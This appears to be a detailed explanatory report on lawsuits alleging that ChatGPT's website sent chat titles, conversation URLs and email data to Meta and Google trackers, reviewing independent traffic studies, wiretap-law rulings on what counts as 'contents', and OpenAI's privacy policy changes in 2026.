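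The lawyers describe hashing more accurately in paragraph 47, where they write that contact details remain "traceable to individuals" even when hashed. They cite two posts by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law. The later post, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), warns companies that hashes "can still be used to identify users". The law firm DLA Piper quotes this passage in *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024).

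JD Supra's *Hashing doesn't mean de-identifying* summarises the FTC's post as arguing that a hash is itself a persistent identifier, which a company can use to track a person over time. If two websites send Google the same hash of an email address, Google can tell that the same address was used on both, even if it does not know the address.

The agency's main example is its case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that allegedly sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. According to the passage quoted in Minimize Regret's *No, Hashing Still Doesn’t Make Your Data Anonymous* (2024), the FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would "undo the hashing". This wording is as loose as the lawyers' "decrypt", since Facebook could compare the hashes with those of its own users' addresses. Facebook allegedly learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements,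 as it could have done with the unhashed addresses.

The lawyers make a similar allegation about Google, but Google's documentation supports only part of it. Google lets site owners use hashed emails to advertise to their own customers. However, in a guide to user-provided data in Analytics, Google writes that it handles the data as a service provider and that the advertiser controls which features are active. If so, Google would use the hashes for OpenAI's campaigns but not for other advertisers' campaigns.

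The comparison with BetterHelp is also limited. Logging in to a counselling service suggests that a person wants help with their mental health, so the hashed email was sensitive even without a record of what they wrote. Logging in to ChatGPT reveals very little, because people use it for many purposes, including homework and recipes. Google would learn something comparable about a ChatGPT user only if it could connect the hash or the account cookie to the title of a sensitive chat.

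## What independent tests of ChatGPT's web traffic found

Researchers at three institutions recorded ChatGPT's web traffic in the spring of 2026, at about the time Couture's lawyers did. A team at Stony Brook University found the site sending chat titles to Meta and email addresses to Google. A team in Madrid found it sending titles and conversation URLs to Google Analytics but saw nothing go to Meta. A team at the University of California, Davis found it sending an outside company a code that identified the chat, but not the title. None of the teams found ChatGPT passing on the text that users typed.

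### LeakyLM

The Madrid team works at IMDEA Networks, an institute that studies data and communication networks. In a project called LeakyLM, it examined the trackers on ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and Perplexity. It left out Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI because their companies also run trackers, which raises different problems. The team announced its results on 6 May, the day after Lim sued, in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), and called them preliminary.

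The researchers repeated their tests, varying whether the user was logged in, which cookies the user accepted, whether the account was free or paid, and whether the chat was in a private mode. A website can load a tracker under some of these conditions and not others.

On ChatGPT, they saw Google Analytics receive the chat title in the field `dt` and the conversation URL in the field `dl`. If a user opened a chat about a sore knee, for example, the request might have included:

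`dt=Knee+Pain+After+Running`
`dl=https://chatgpt.com/c/...`

This happened only for people logged in to a free account, whether they accepted or rejected cookies. The result supports the lawyers' allegation that Google received chat titles, and PPC Land reported the same field, `dt`, from the lawyers' capture. It also confirms that Google received the conversation URL. The researchers did not report ChatGPT sending Google a hashed email.

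The restriction to free accounts could matter for the class action, because the proposed class does not distinguish between free and paying users. If the site behaved the same way in the United States, Google Analytics would not have received paying subscribers' chat titles.

The finding about cookies is easy to overstate because a browser can send Google a page title without a cookie. A user who rejected cookies may therefore have sent Google a title that was harder to connect with them. Rejecting cookies still did not stop the browser from sending the title, though most people would probably have wanted it to.

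The same researchers and two new co-authors later wrote a longer paper, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). They tested the websites of nine chatbots and the Android apps of eight. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that they ran all these tests in Spain in May 2026. For the web tests, they used Chrome and typed health questions, posing as a user with a medical condition. They compared guest, free and paid use, and tried accepting cookies, rejecting non-essential ones and ignoring the cookie banner. They ran each combination once because pilot tests had given the same result every time.

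Six of the nine websites sent trackers data derived from a conversation. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that ChatGPT was one of five that sent the link to the chat, but names only Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as sending titles. This differs from the LeakyLM result. OpenAI may have stopped sending titles to Google between the two rounds of tests, or Zahn's short summary may have left ChatGPT out. The Madrid finding that ChatGPT sent conversation URLs is therefore more consistent than the finding that it sent titles.

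### What the Content-Security-Policy header proves

LeakyLM did not observe the Meta Pixel sending anything from ChatGPT.com, but it found Meta's domain in the site's Content-Security-Policy header. A web server sends this header with a page to list the domains from which the page may load scripts and to which it may send data. The browser blocks all others. The header's main purpose is to stop malicious code that an attacker has inserted into a page from contacting a domain that is not on the list.

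A much simplified header that allows the Pixel might look like this:

`script-src 'self' connect.facebook.net; connect-src 'self' www.facebook.com`

Here `'self'` means the site's own domain. The first part lets the page run scripts from its own server and from the server where Meta keeps the Pixel's code. The second part lets those scripts send data back to the site or to Facebook. Without such entries, the browser would normally block the Pixel.

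An entry for Meta therefore suggests that somebody responsible for the site chose to allow Meta's code or traffic. It does not show that the Pixel was on the page, that it ran or that it sent a chat title. OpenAI could have added the entry for a campaign it later abandoned, or for pages unrelated to chats. *Penny for Your Prompts*, by the Stony Brook team (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), likewise says that an entry "does not necessarily imply active data collection". It reports 56 outside domains in Claude's header and 66 in that of You.com, another AI chatbot.

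ChatGPT's header also allowed domains belonging to TikTok, LinkedIn, Bing and Reddit, but the LeakyLM researchers saw none of these companies' trackers fire either. Bekos and colleagues, who did find ChatGPT sending data to Meta, name only Meta and Google as recipients of titles and email addresses. A domain's presence in the header is therefore not enough to show that its owner receives chat data.

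The header would have been stronger evidence if Meta's domain had been missing, because the lawyers' capture would then have been hard to explain. The Internet Archive often saves a page's headers along with the page, so its old copies of ChatGPT.com might show when OpenAI first allowed Meta's domain.

### "Tracking Conversations"

The Davis researchers tested more chatbots than the LeakyLM team but tested each one less extensively. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened new accounts on 20 chatbots and typed "pregnancy test near me" into each. They chose this query because it combines a health matter with the user's location. PPC Land dates the first version of their paper to 30 April and the revised version to 13 May, the day Couture sued.

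For each chatbot, the researchers opened the site in a fresh Chrome browser, sent the question and recorded the traffic until the answer was complete. They then searched the recording for the question, words from it, the chat's title and URL, and the test account's name and email address. Trackers often encode or hash such data, so the researchers also searched for dozens of altered versions of each item, such as a hashed email address.

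Of the 20 chatbots, 17 shared information with at least one third party. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records what visitors see and do on a page. ChatGPT's results were much milder:

| What the researchers looked for | Result for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| The question as typed | Not found in requests to third parties |
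| Words from the question, including in a chat title | Not found in requests to third parties |
| Full conversation URL | Not found in requests to third parties |
| Chat identifier (the code for one chat) | Found in the address of a request to a third party |
| Name and email address of the account | Found in headers and cookies, probably in requests to OpenAI itself |
| IP address and browser details in the body of a request | Not found |
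| Meta's `_fbp` cookie | ChatGPT is not among the six chatbots they list as sending it to Meta |
| Any of this in a temporary chat | Nothing about the chat or the user reached a third party |

The row about names and email addresses needs some caution. Jazlan and colleagues name Claude, Mistral, Perplexity and several other chatbots as sending such details to other companies, but not ChatGPT. A site's own login cookies often contain account details, which would explain ChatGPT's result without any tracker.

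ChatGPT's chat identifier reached between one and four outside companies. This agrees reasonably well with the two Madrid studies, since the identifier is the part of the conversation URL that distinguishes one chat from another.

The missing title is weaker evidence than it seems. Bekos and colleagues argue that a test with one question will miss many titles, because a tracker may send its report before the chatbot has written the title. They tested this on nine chatbots, using a version of Chromium, the browser Chrome is built on, that logs everything a script does. Six sent the title or the question to a third party soon after the user asked it, and all nine sent the title when the user went back to an earlier chat.

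The reason is that a chatbot's website usually stays loaded while the user moves between chats, and trackers treat each move as a visit to a new page. They then report that page's title, which by then describes the user's question. A person who asks ChatGPT one question and closes the tab might therefore send no title, while a person who looks back through ten old chats might send ten. Jazlan and colleagues stopped recording when the first answer was complete, so they would have missed any titles sent later.

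The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT sent usage data to an address on its own domain, `chatgpt.com/ces/`. The data included fields associated with Datadog, which monitors software for faults, and Statsig, which runs experiments on websites. They counted these requests as OpenAI's own traffic because the browser sent them to ChatGPT's domain. OpenAI's servers could have passed the data on to other companies.

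The most reassuring result came from temporary chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of the user's history. ChatGPT still contacted a third party during such a chat, but the researchers found nothing in the traffic about the conversation or the user's identity. OpenAI offers the mode to limit what ChatGPT itself remembers and learns from a chat, so a user worried about trackers might not think to use it.

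### The test that found Meta

Bekos and colleagues come closest to repeating the lawyers' result. They tested 42 chatbots from the eastern United States between 6 and 20 May 2026 and accepted cookies wherever a site asked. On each general-purpose chatbot that allowed it, they created one account with a Gmail address and another with an address on their own mail server. They asked about the weather in a city, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods, then switched back and forth between the two chats.

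ChatGPT sent the chat title to Meta and the account's email address to Google. Bekos and colleagues counted an email address whether it appeared in plain text, encoded or hashed, so their result fits the lawyers' account of a hashed email at login. This makes it much less likely that the capture from 28 April was a fluke or was caused by something unusual on the lawyers' computer. A separate team used its own accounts and questions and found the same kind of data going to Meta.

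However, the lawyers allege that Google received the chat title as well as the email address. LeakyLM supports them, but Bekos and colleagues list Google as receiving only the email address. In their test, ChatGPT was among the chatbots that sent the two kinds of data to different companies, so Meta learned the subject of the chat and Google learned the email address. Eight of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that exposed titles or questions also sent an email address to the same company.

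Meta could still have identified a user whose browser sent it Facebook's account cookies. Bekos and colleagues started every session with a browser that had no such cookies, and Jazlan and colleagues also used fresh browsers. The lawyers' capture is therefore the only reported evidence that a title from ChatGPT reached Meta together with a Facebook ID.

The Stony Brook team also explains how the Pixel probably obtained the title. On all five chatbots where the team could examine Meta's script, the script read the text in the page's title element, as it would on a shop's website. The team could not examine the script on ChatGPT because OpenAI had removed the trackers before that part of the study. Bekos and colleagues conclude that tracking tools mostly collect this information inadvertently, because their designers had ordinary page titles in mind. This supports the possibility that OpenAI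 never specifically decided to send chat titles to Meta.

The study recorded only one session for each combination of chatbot and account, and the reviewers who accepted the paper raised concerns about the small number. Its traffic logs are public, which should make the result easier to check than most. Lawyers on either side could check the ChatGPT sessions to see whether the title appeared in `pmd[title]`, the field reported from the complaint's capture.

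### Why did only some tests find the Pixel?

The table shows what each source reports about ChatGPT's website. "Not stated" in the fourth column means the test was not designed around the user's cookie choice or no choice has been reported.

| Source and recipient | Data | Type of user | Cookie choice | Date and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couture's complaint: Meta | Chat title, Facebook cookies | Browser apparently logged in to Facebook | Not stated | 28 April 2026, probably eastern US |
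| Couture's complaint: Google | Chat title, hashed email, Google cookies | Logged in to ChatGPT | Not stated | 28 April 2026, probably eastern US |
| LeakyLM: Google | Chat title, conversation URL | Free account, logged in | Accepted or rejected | Announced 6 May 2026, probably Spain |
| LeakyLM: Meta | Nothing seen | All types tested | Accepted or rejected | Announced 6 May 2026, probably Spain |
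| Jazlan and colleagues: one to four third parties | Chat identifier | New account | Not stated | First version 30 April 2026, probably California |
| Bekos and colleagues: Meta | Chat title | Free account | Accepted | 6–20 May 2026, eastern US |
| Bekos and colleagues: Google | Email address | Free account | Accepted | 6–20 May 2026, eastern US |
| Oliveira and colleagues: trackers | Conversation URL | Guest, free and paid use tested | Accepted, rejected and ignored | May 2026, Spain |

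LeakyLM suggests four reasons why its tests might have missed trackers that the header allowed: the account type, the user's location, the test group the site had assigned the user to, and data sent directly from OpenAI's servers.

Differences in location would explain the results fairly well. Both tests that found the Pixel probably took place in the eastern United States, since the lawyers' capture shows Eastern times and Bekos and colleagues say they tested there. The LeakyLM team, which did not find it, works in Madrid. European law generally requires a website to get permission before it uses cookies for advertising, so companies often run fewer trackers there. But the LeakyLM researchers did not see the Pixel even when they accepted all cookies. If location is the explanation, OpenAI had probably switched the Pixel off in Spain altogether rather than waiting for users to agree.

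The Davis result complicates this, because California is in the United States too. Jazlan and colleagues do not say where their browser was, but PPC Land places the research at Davis. Their test was short, so they might have missed a title, but that does not explain why they would have missed the Pixel itself, which normally reports a page view and sets the `_fbp` cookie as soon as a page loads. This could matter for Couture, who lives in San Diego, because the reported evidence that ChatGPT sent titles to Meta seems to come entirely from the other side of the country. The one test probably done in her state does not list ChatGPT among the sites that sent Meta its cookie.

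Whether the researchers accepted cookies might explain the difference. Bekos and colleagues accepted them, while Jazlan and colleagues write on their project page that they did not evaluate how sites ask for consent. If ChatGPT loaded the Pixel only after a user clicked "accept", and Jazlan and colleagues never did, they would not have seen the Pixel.

Account type explains less. The LeakyLM researchers tried free and paid accounts and found the Pixel on neither, whereas Bekos and colleagues found it with free accounts. Bekos and colleagues also compared an account registered with Gmail to a second account. With the Gmail account, ChatGPT and three other chatbots each sent about 12 to 24 times as many requests containing a title or question. The researchers warn that one session per account is too little to establish a pattern.

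That difference might instead exist because the users were in different test groups. Companies often divide users at random and show each group a slightly different version of a website to see which works better. If OpenAI was testing the Pixel on some users, two people with the same plan in the same city could have sent Meta different data. The Statsig fields that Jazlan and colleagues found suggest that ChatGPT had a system for running such tests, but nobody has shown that OpenAI used it to decide who got the Pixel.

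None of these tests could detect any data that OpenAI's servers sent directly to other companies. Meta's Conversions API, for example, lets a company's server report events to Meta without involving the visitor's browser. LeakyLM describes a settings file on Claude's website that listed this tool among eleven services to which Anthropic's servers could forward data. It does not report a similar file for ChatGPT. Meta could have received data from OpenAI's servers even when a test found none, but this cannot explain why the lawyers' browser contacted Meta and the browser in Madrid did not.

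A simpler possibility is that OpenAI introduced the Pixel in late April. The Davis team had finished its first version by 30 April, and the LeakyLM team had probably done much of its testing before then. The lawyers made their capture on 28 April, and Bekos and colleagues started on 6 May. PPC Land reports that OpenAI changed its US privacy policy on 30 April to disclose that it shared user information with marketing partners. A late start would explain most of the results without requiring any difference between Spain, California and New York, but it would undermine Couture's claim that Meta received her data throughout 2025 and 2026. OpenAI could easily settle the question from its own records.

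### Who can open a conversation URL?

The LeakyLM researchers introduced their findings by writing that trackers in the four services "leak user conversations", which goes further than their evidence for ChatGPT. The newsletter writer ndurner made this objection in *LeakyLM* soon after the findings came out, and it is largely right.

The objection depends on what happens when someone other than the user opens a conversation URL. ChatGPT's server checks whether the visitor is logged in to the account that owns the chat. If Google's computers requested a URL they had received through Google Analytics, they would not have the user's login cookie, so the server should block the request. LeakyLM reports that, for both guests and people with free accounts, only the owner can open a ChatGPT conversation unless the owner has shared it.

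By contrast, anyone with the link could read a Grok chat by default, or a chat by a Perplexity user who had not logged in. If a tracker received that link, its owner could read the whole conversation. Perplexity stopped using the Meta Pixel at the start of April, shortly after a user sued the company.

The researchers said they had no evidence that a tracker's owner had read any chats, even for Grok and Perplexity, and Zahn reports that they repeated this in the later paper. They showed that a tracker's owner could read chats on some services, which is a serious security problem. For ChatGPT, they showed only that Google received the title and a link it could not normally use.

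Some of the researchers' general statements go further than their ChatGPT results, which name only Google, and only for free accounts. In answer to a common question, they told people who had used any of the four chatbots while logged in that their conversation URLs and potentially identifying data had gone to networks "including Meta, Google, and TikTok". The broader claim spread quickly. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Major AI Chatbots Leak User Conversations to Advertising Trackers* (2026) lists ChatGPT first among chatbots "leaking sensitive user conversation data" to Meta, Google and TikTok.

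ndurner's correction has a similar weakness, because it describes what remains for ChatGPT and Claude together. The combined list includes email addresses, advertising cookies and data sent to Meta and TikTok, most of which the researchers found only on Claude. In fairness to the LeakyLM team, IMDEA Networks used more careful wording in its press release, where it referred to the "potential transmission of information related to user conversations". The objection also leaves the chat title untouched. Google did not need to open the chat to read the title, because the title was in the request.

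### Changes after May 2026

OpenAI has since removed the trackers that collected chat titles. Bekos and colleagues confirmed this before they submitted their paper and found that Grok had removed its trackers too. They do not give a date for the removal, but they write that they took all their measurements between 6 and 20 May. If those include the part of the study from which they had to exclude ChatGPT, OpenAI removed the trackers by 20 May, about two weeks after Lim sued and one week after Couture did.

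The lawsuits are an obvious possible reason for the removal, but OpenAI may also have been responding to the LeakyLM findings or making a change it had already planned. Because of the removal, nobody can now repeat the lawyers' test on the live site, and the case depends on how ChatGPT.com treated users before the change. Recordings from April and May, including the public logs from Stony Brook, are therefore more valuable.

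By September, OpenAI was running a tracker of its own. *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) describes a cookie called `__obi`, which OpenAI uses in its advertising business. While a person is using ChatGPT, the site creates a random identifier and requests from OpenAI's server a signed message that links the identifier to the person's account. The message expires after 60 seconds, but the identifier remains in the browser as a cookie. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT put OpenAI's code on their websites. When the person visits one of those sites, the browser can send OpenAI the cookie and details of the page.

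Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and compared it with several months of traffic from 936 advertisers' trackers. The design strongly suggests that OpenAI can connect a visit to an online shop with a ChatGPT account. However, Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) notes that the final match would happen on OpenAI's servers, where Buchodi could not observe it.

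This tracker tells OpenAI what people do on other websites, whereas Couture alleges that OpenAI told Meta and Google what people did on ChatGPT. The tracker is therefore not evidence for her claims. A news report that ChatGPT "tracks" its users could refer to either practice.

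## How much a chat title reveals about a conversation

The recorded traffic from ChatGPT.com contains chat titles, but some press coverage suggested that OpenAI had handed over the chats themselves. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Handing Over Your Intimate Personal Information*, wrote that the suit accuses the company of sharing "user chat queries". PPC Land referred to "live user conversations" going to advertising platforms. The complaint could lead readers to the same conclusion, because Bursor & Fisher allege in it that the trackers send information that "transcribes the communication's content". Later, under one of the California wiretap claims, they allege only that OpenAI intended to help Meta and Google learn "some meaning" of users' queries, which fits the recorded traffic much better.

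A company that has only the title of a long conversation knows the subject, but not the symptoms, names or sums of money the user mentioned, or what ChatGPT advised.

ChatGPT titles chats so that users can tell them apart, which only works if the title describes what the person asked about. It would therefore be just as misleading to call the title technical data, like the time of a visit or the type of browser.

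### How ChatGPT writes a title

The day after Couture sued, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy association IAPP, offered an informed guess on LinkedIn about how ChatGPT titles chats. PPC Land quotes him as saying that it probably sends a second request to a language model, asking it to summarise the user's opening prompt, and perhaps the start of the reply, as a short title.

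The lawyers' Super Bowl example is consistent with chat titles being AI-generated summaries, because the title corrects their spelling, "Superbowl", and turns the question into a label. A program that copied the user's first few words would not have done that. PPC Land attributes the point about AI-generated summaries to the complaint, but the complaint's text does not include it. The omission is odd, because this is one of Couture's better arguments.

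If the title depends on the opening prompt, it may be a poor guide to the rest of the chat. A person might ask how to sleep better and admit to a drinking problem ten messages later, and the title could still be "Tips for Better Sleep". Another person might describe the drinking in the first sentence and get a title that mentions it. Users can also rename their chats in their own words.

Zweifel-Keegan thought a chat title was "essentially the same type of data" as any other page title that a pixel transmits. The major difference is that ordinary page titles are static, while ChatGPT generates chat titles during the interaction. A hospital can review its page titles before it installs a tracker and keep the tracker off a page about breast cancer, but OpenAI cannot review chat titles in advance.

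He added that sending sensitive data this way could violate people's expectations of privacy, but he did not know whether titles contain such data. OpenAI might instruct the model to keep health information, personal details and explicit content out of titles. If so, a chat about a cancer diagnosis might be called "Medical Question", and Meta would learn very little from the title.

The independent tests of ChatGPT's traffic do not settle this. The Stony Brook team asked about the weather and a dentist, questions that would be unlikely to trigger a filter. The Davis team asked about a pregnancy test and found no title in the traffic.

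ChatGPT users can check how revealing their chat titles are by looking at their list of past chats. Somebody who asked about divorce in April 2026, for example, can see what ChatGPT called that chat, unless they have deleted or renamed it. Couture's list would show how revealing her titles were, but it would not prove that Meta or Google received them.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a user types, "I have three ripe bananas but no eggs. What can I bake before my sister arrives at four?" ChatGPT titles the chat "Eggless Banana Baking Ideas".

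Another user types: "My doctor found a lump in my left breast on Tuesday. I'm 34, my mother died of breast cancer, and I haven't told my husband yet. What should I ask before the biopsy?" If no filter makes the title vaguer, ChatGPT titles this chat "Questions Before Breast Biopsy".

| What the recipient has | Baking chat | Biopsy chat |
|---|---|---|
| Title alone | Somebody wants to bake with bananas and without eggs | Somebody has a question about a breast biopsy, and might be a patient, a relative or a nursing student |
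| Title and conversation URL | Repeated reports with this URL concern the same chat, which the user opened on one afternoon | Repeated reports concern the same chat, which the user reopened on nine days over three weeks |
| Title and an identifier linked to a name | A named person probably bakes | A named person asked about a breast biopsy and may well be facing one |
| Full text of the prompt | Her sister is coming at four | Her age, her mother's death and what she has not told her husband |

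The title leaves out most of what the second user wrote, including the detail about her husband, which she might least want anyone to know. But it mentions the biopsy, which may be the most useful fact in the message to an advertiser or an insurer.

The recipient normally cannot open the chat, but the conversation URL can still show that a person keeps returning to it. Someone who returns to a chat about a biopsy over three weeks is probably doing more than checking a fact for a class.

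A chat title reveals the most when it is sent with a Facebook ID, because Meta can then link it to someone whose name, friends and photographs it already has. But if the user was asking about a biopsy on behalf of a friend, Meta could associate the biopsy with the wrong person.

An identifier also lets the recipient combine titles. "Questions Before Breast Biopsy", "Sick Leave Rules in California" and "Writing a Will Without a Lawyer" reveal much more together than separately.

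### Is a chat title "contents"?

Couture's wiretap claims depend partly on whether a chat title counts as the contents of a communication. The federal wiretap law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), bans the interception of contents, which it defines to include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning of that communication". California's 1967 wiretapping law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), requires the consent of all parties and protects the "contents or meaning" of a message. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, gives "contents" the same meaning under both laws, so the answer should normally be the same for both.

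The federal definition, read on its own, seems to cover a chat title easily because it includes any information about a message's meaning and does not require a copy of the message. However, courts exclude data about who communicated and where a message went, even when that data gives a clue to the message's subject.

The main precedent is *In re Zynga Privacy Litigation*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in May 2014. When Facebook users clicked on an advertisement or the icon of a Zynga game, their browsers automatically sent the advertiser or Zynga their Facebook ID and the address of the page they were on. The court held that neither counted as the contents of a communication under ECPA. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Holds Facebook IDs and URLs Not Content Under ECPA* explains that the judges compared the ID to a name and the page's URL to a physical address, both of which ECPA treats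 as "record" information.

The plaintiffs replied that anyone who had a person's Facebook ID could use it to find out more about them. According to *Disclosing Unique User IDs In URLs Doesn't Violate ECPA*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court said this made no difference. The court also distinguished an earlier case, *Pharmatrak*, in which outsiders had obtained personal details that people typed into a form. The judges left room for cases of that kind, observing that the data was "not a search term or similar communication made by the user" (quoted in Dorsey's *The Uphill Climb Continues for Privacy Class Act*, 2014).

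Under *Zynga*, the Facebook ID in the lawyers' capture is not contents. A ChatGPT conversation URL probably isn't either, because its string of letters and digits means nothing to a reader. Many other websites put descriptive words in their URLs. *In re Meta Pixel Order* (2025), from litigation over the Pixel on tax-filing websites, gives the example of a URL containing "claiming-boyfriend-on-taxes". ChatGPT.com puts the descriptive words in the title instead, so rulings on descriptive URLs are a better guide to ChatGPT's titles than to its URLs.

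### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed of these rulings is *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A woman with anorexia had visited an eating disorder treatment company's website, which used the Pixel with its default settings. Judge Vince Chhabria held that the URLs Meta received were contents because they showed that she had researched anorexia, explored treatment options and clicked through to a self-assessment form. He gave extra weight to data about her path through the site and the time she spent on each page.

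The Pixel had also reported that she clicked a button labelled "For Me", but not the question it answered. The company argued that a "disembodied" answer could not be contents. Chhabria said the plaintiff's view "seems right" but did not need to decide the point. If a two-word answer without its question can be contents, a four-word summary of a question probably can be too. The company won anyway because Chhabria found that Meta had not read the data in transit.

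In a footnote, Chhabria also contrasted shopping for a football jersey with shopping for eating disorder services, and wrote that only the second was clearly private enough to give someone a right to sue. The footnote was about standing, the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered a real injury, rather than the meaning of "contents". It is still awkward for Couture's lawyers, because their only worked example is about football.

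A January 2026 ruling comes closer to addressing page titles. In *Krzyzek v. OpenX*, a case about an advertising technology company, the data allegedly included complete URLs containing full article titles. Judge Susan Illston found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged the interception of contents and let both the ECPA and CIPA wiretap claims proceed, according to National Law Review's *Cross Site Tracking Survives* (2026). If an article's static title counts as contents because it reveals what someone was reading, there is at least as strong a reason to count a title based on what someone wrote.

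In June 2026, another judge in the same district allowed a CIPA wiretap claim about the Pixel on an online pharmacy's website to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiff alleged that Meta learned the contents of his communications with the site.

The Ninth Circuit took a fairly generous view of what a plaintiff must allege in *Mikulsky v. Bloomingdale's, LLC* (2025). The plaintiff said that software on the department store's website had recorded her mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and URLs. A judge in San Diego had found that this data did not count as contents, according to National Law Review. The appeals court reversed the dismissal of her CIPA claim, writing that she had alleged the capture of contents and not merely the communications' "characteristics". The decision is unpublished, so it does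 not bind other courts, and the data in that case included keystrokes, which are much closer to the full text of a message than a title is.

Other judges have defined "contents" more narrowly. In *Ramos v. Gap* (July 2025), a plaintiff complained that the clothing company tracked what she did with its marketing emails. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses CIPA Suit Alleging Use of Email Marketing Pixels* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the case, reasoning that clicks and URLs were not contents and that CIPA protected only "the communication itself".

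*Wright v. TrueCare*, also from 2025, may be the most worrying precedent for Couture, because it comes from her own district and the plaintiff left out the same kind of detail that Couture's complaint lacks. The plaintiff had visited a healthcare provider's website and obtained a record of six events logged by the Pixel. Fisher Phillips' *Court Tosses Most Claims in Healthcare Pixel Privacy Suit* explains that the record labelled the events as searches, contacts or page views but did not show what she had searched for or viewed. She did not supply those details herself, and the judge dismissed her wiretap claims. National Law Review's *When “Pixel Cases” Meet Reality* (2025) concluded that plaintiffs must identify their own search terms and URLs.

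Couture's original complaint quotes none of her own questions or titles. Her lawyers' capture is more informative than Wright's record because it contains the words of a title, but the title is probably not hers. Quoting one or two titles from her own chat history would do much to show what her titles revealed.

None of these trial court rulings binds Judge Huff, and they are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026) described judges as "all over the map" on tracking pixels and CIPA.

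### The best case for each side

Couture's best argument starts from the word "purport" in the statutory definition. It means the gist of a message, and ChatGPT produces a title by working out the gist of what a user wrote. For a short question, the title is also almost identical to a search term, which the Ninth Circuit gave as an example of something that differs from address data. Many people would type "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" into Google, for instance. She could add that ChatGPT sends the title to the user, which arguably makes it part of ChatGPT's side of the conversation as well as a summary of the user's side.

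OpenAI's best argument is that the user did not write the title. In *Zynga*, the court noted that the disputed data came from a header "automatically generated by the web browser". JD Supra's *Social Media Class Actions Buy the Farm* contrasts this with what users create, such as private messages. ChatGPT also generates its titles automatically. OpenAI could compare a title to a folder label, which helps people find a document but is not the document, and could cite *Ramos* for the view that only the communication itself is protected.

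Couture's argument seems stronger, because a ChatGPT title changes with the user's question, while the browser in *Zynga* would have sent the same header whatever the user had written. A summary can also disclose what a conversation was about without repeating any of its words. OpenAI's argument works better for titles that reveal little, such as "Medical Question" or "Help With Email", and for any title a tracker reads before ChatGPT replaces the page's default heading.

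This variation could cause trouble later, because Couture wants to represent millions of people. If some ChatGPT titles are contents and others are not, OpenAI can argue that a court would have to examine them user by user. A 2014 post about *Zynga* on Eric Goldman's blog made a similar point. It conceded that a URL often gives a clue to a page's subject, but doubted that plaintiffs could make the argument work for a whole class.

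## What OpenAI's policies told users about tracking

Until 30 April 2026, OpenAI told American users that it did not use their personal data for targeted advertising. Couture's lawyers captured a chat title going to Meta two days before that. OpenAI then rewrote its US privacy policy to allow some sharing with "marketing partners", but kept promising that it did not share conversations with them. Its cookie policy had listed Meta and Google cookies since at least December 2025, but none of these policies mentioned chat titles.

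The wording matters in court because a company accused of wiretapping can argue that users consented to what its policies disclosed.

### The privacy policy before 30 April 2026

Despite its name, OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), dated 27 June 2025, is probably the policy that applied to Americans at the time. It has a section for residents of US states and refers only Europeans to a different policy.

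In the policy, OpenAI counted prompts as personal data and wrote that it might disclose personal data to "vendors and service providers", including providers of "web analytics services". It said these companies would use the data only on OpenAI's instructions and for work they did for OpenAI. A careful reader could have worked out that an analytics company might process their prompts.

The section for US states was much more reassuring about advertising. OpenAI wrote that it did not "share" personal data for "cross-contextual behavioral advertising" or process it for "targeted advertising" purposes. Both are legal terms that roughly mean choosing a person's advertisements based on what they did on other companies' websites. If OpenAI had used Pixel data to show ChatGPT's visitors an advertisement on Instagram, that would normally have counted. California, where Couture lives, is one of 19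 states that OpenAI's *U.S. State Privacy Laws* (2026) lists as requiring specific disclosures.

The denial was still in place shortly before the lawyers' test. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026), dated 1 April, repeats it word for word. The Korean policy is weaker evidence of what Americans were reading, because OpenAI had updated its US policy separately on 9 February, according to Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy* (2026), which compares saved copies of the US policy, reports that the denial was in the 22 April copy but not the 1 May copy. A language model wrote that comparison and nobody checked it, but Safna's *ChatGPT Cookies Explained* (2025) had also reported the denial in the US policy on 31 December.

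From late June 2025, if not earlier, Couture was probably using ChatGPT under a policy in which OpenAI denied targeted advertising. The new text took effect only 13 days before she sued.

The capture does not prove that the denial was false. Many state privacy laws exclude data that a company uses only to measure how well its advertisements work, and OpenAI might have used the Pixel only to count people who signed up after clicking an advertisement. The denial would be much harder to defend if OpenAI built advertising audiences from visits to ChatGPT.com, or if Meta used the reports to target other companies' advertisements. OpenAI's advertising account with Meta should show whether OpenAI built such audiences.

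### The change on 30 April

In the new policy, OpenAI wrote that it shares "limited information" with "select marketing partners who are not service providers" to promote its products on other companies' sites and apps. Service providers have to follow OpenAI's instructions, but OpenAI did not promise that marketing partners would. It acknowledged that some state laws call this sharing "targeted advertising". It also wrote that it does not "sell" personal data and does not share data this way for users it knows are under 18.

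This wording is from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) of 18 May. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the policy differs from the 30 April version in only two sentences. One gives the date, and the other adds another way for logged-out users to opt out.

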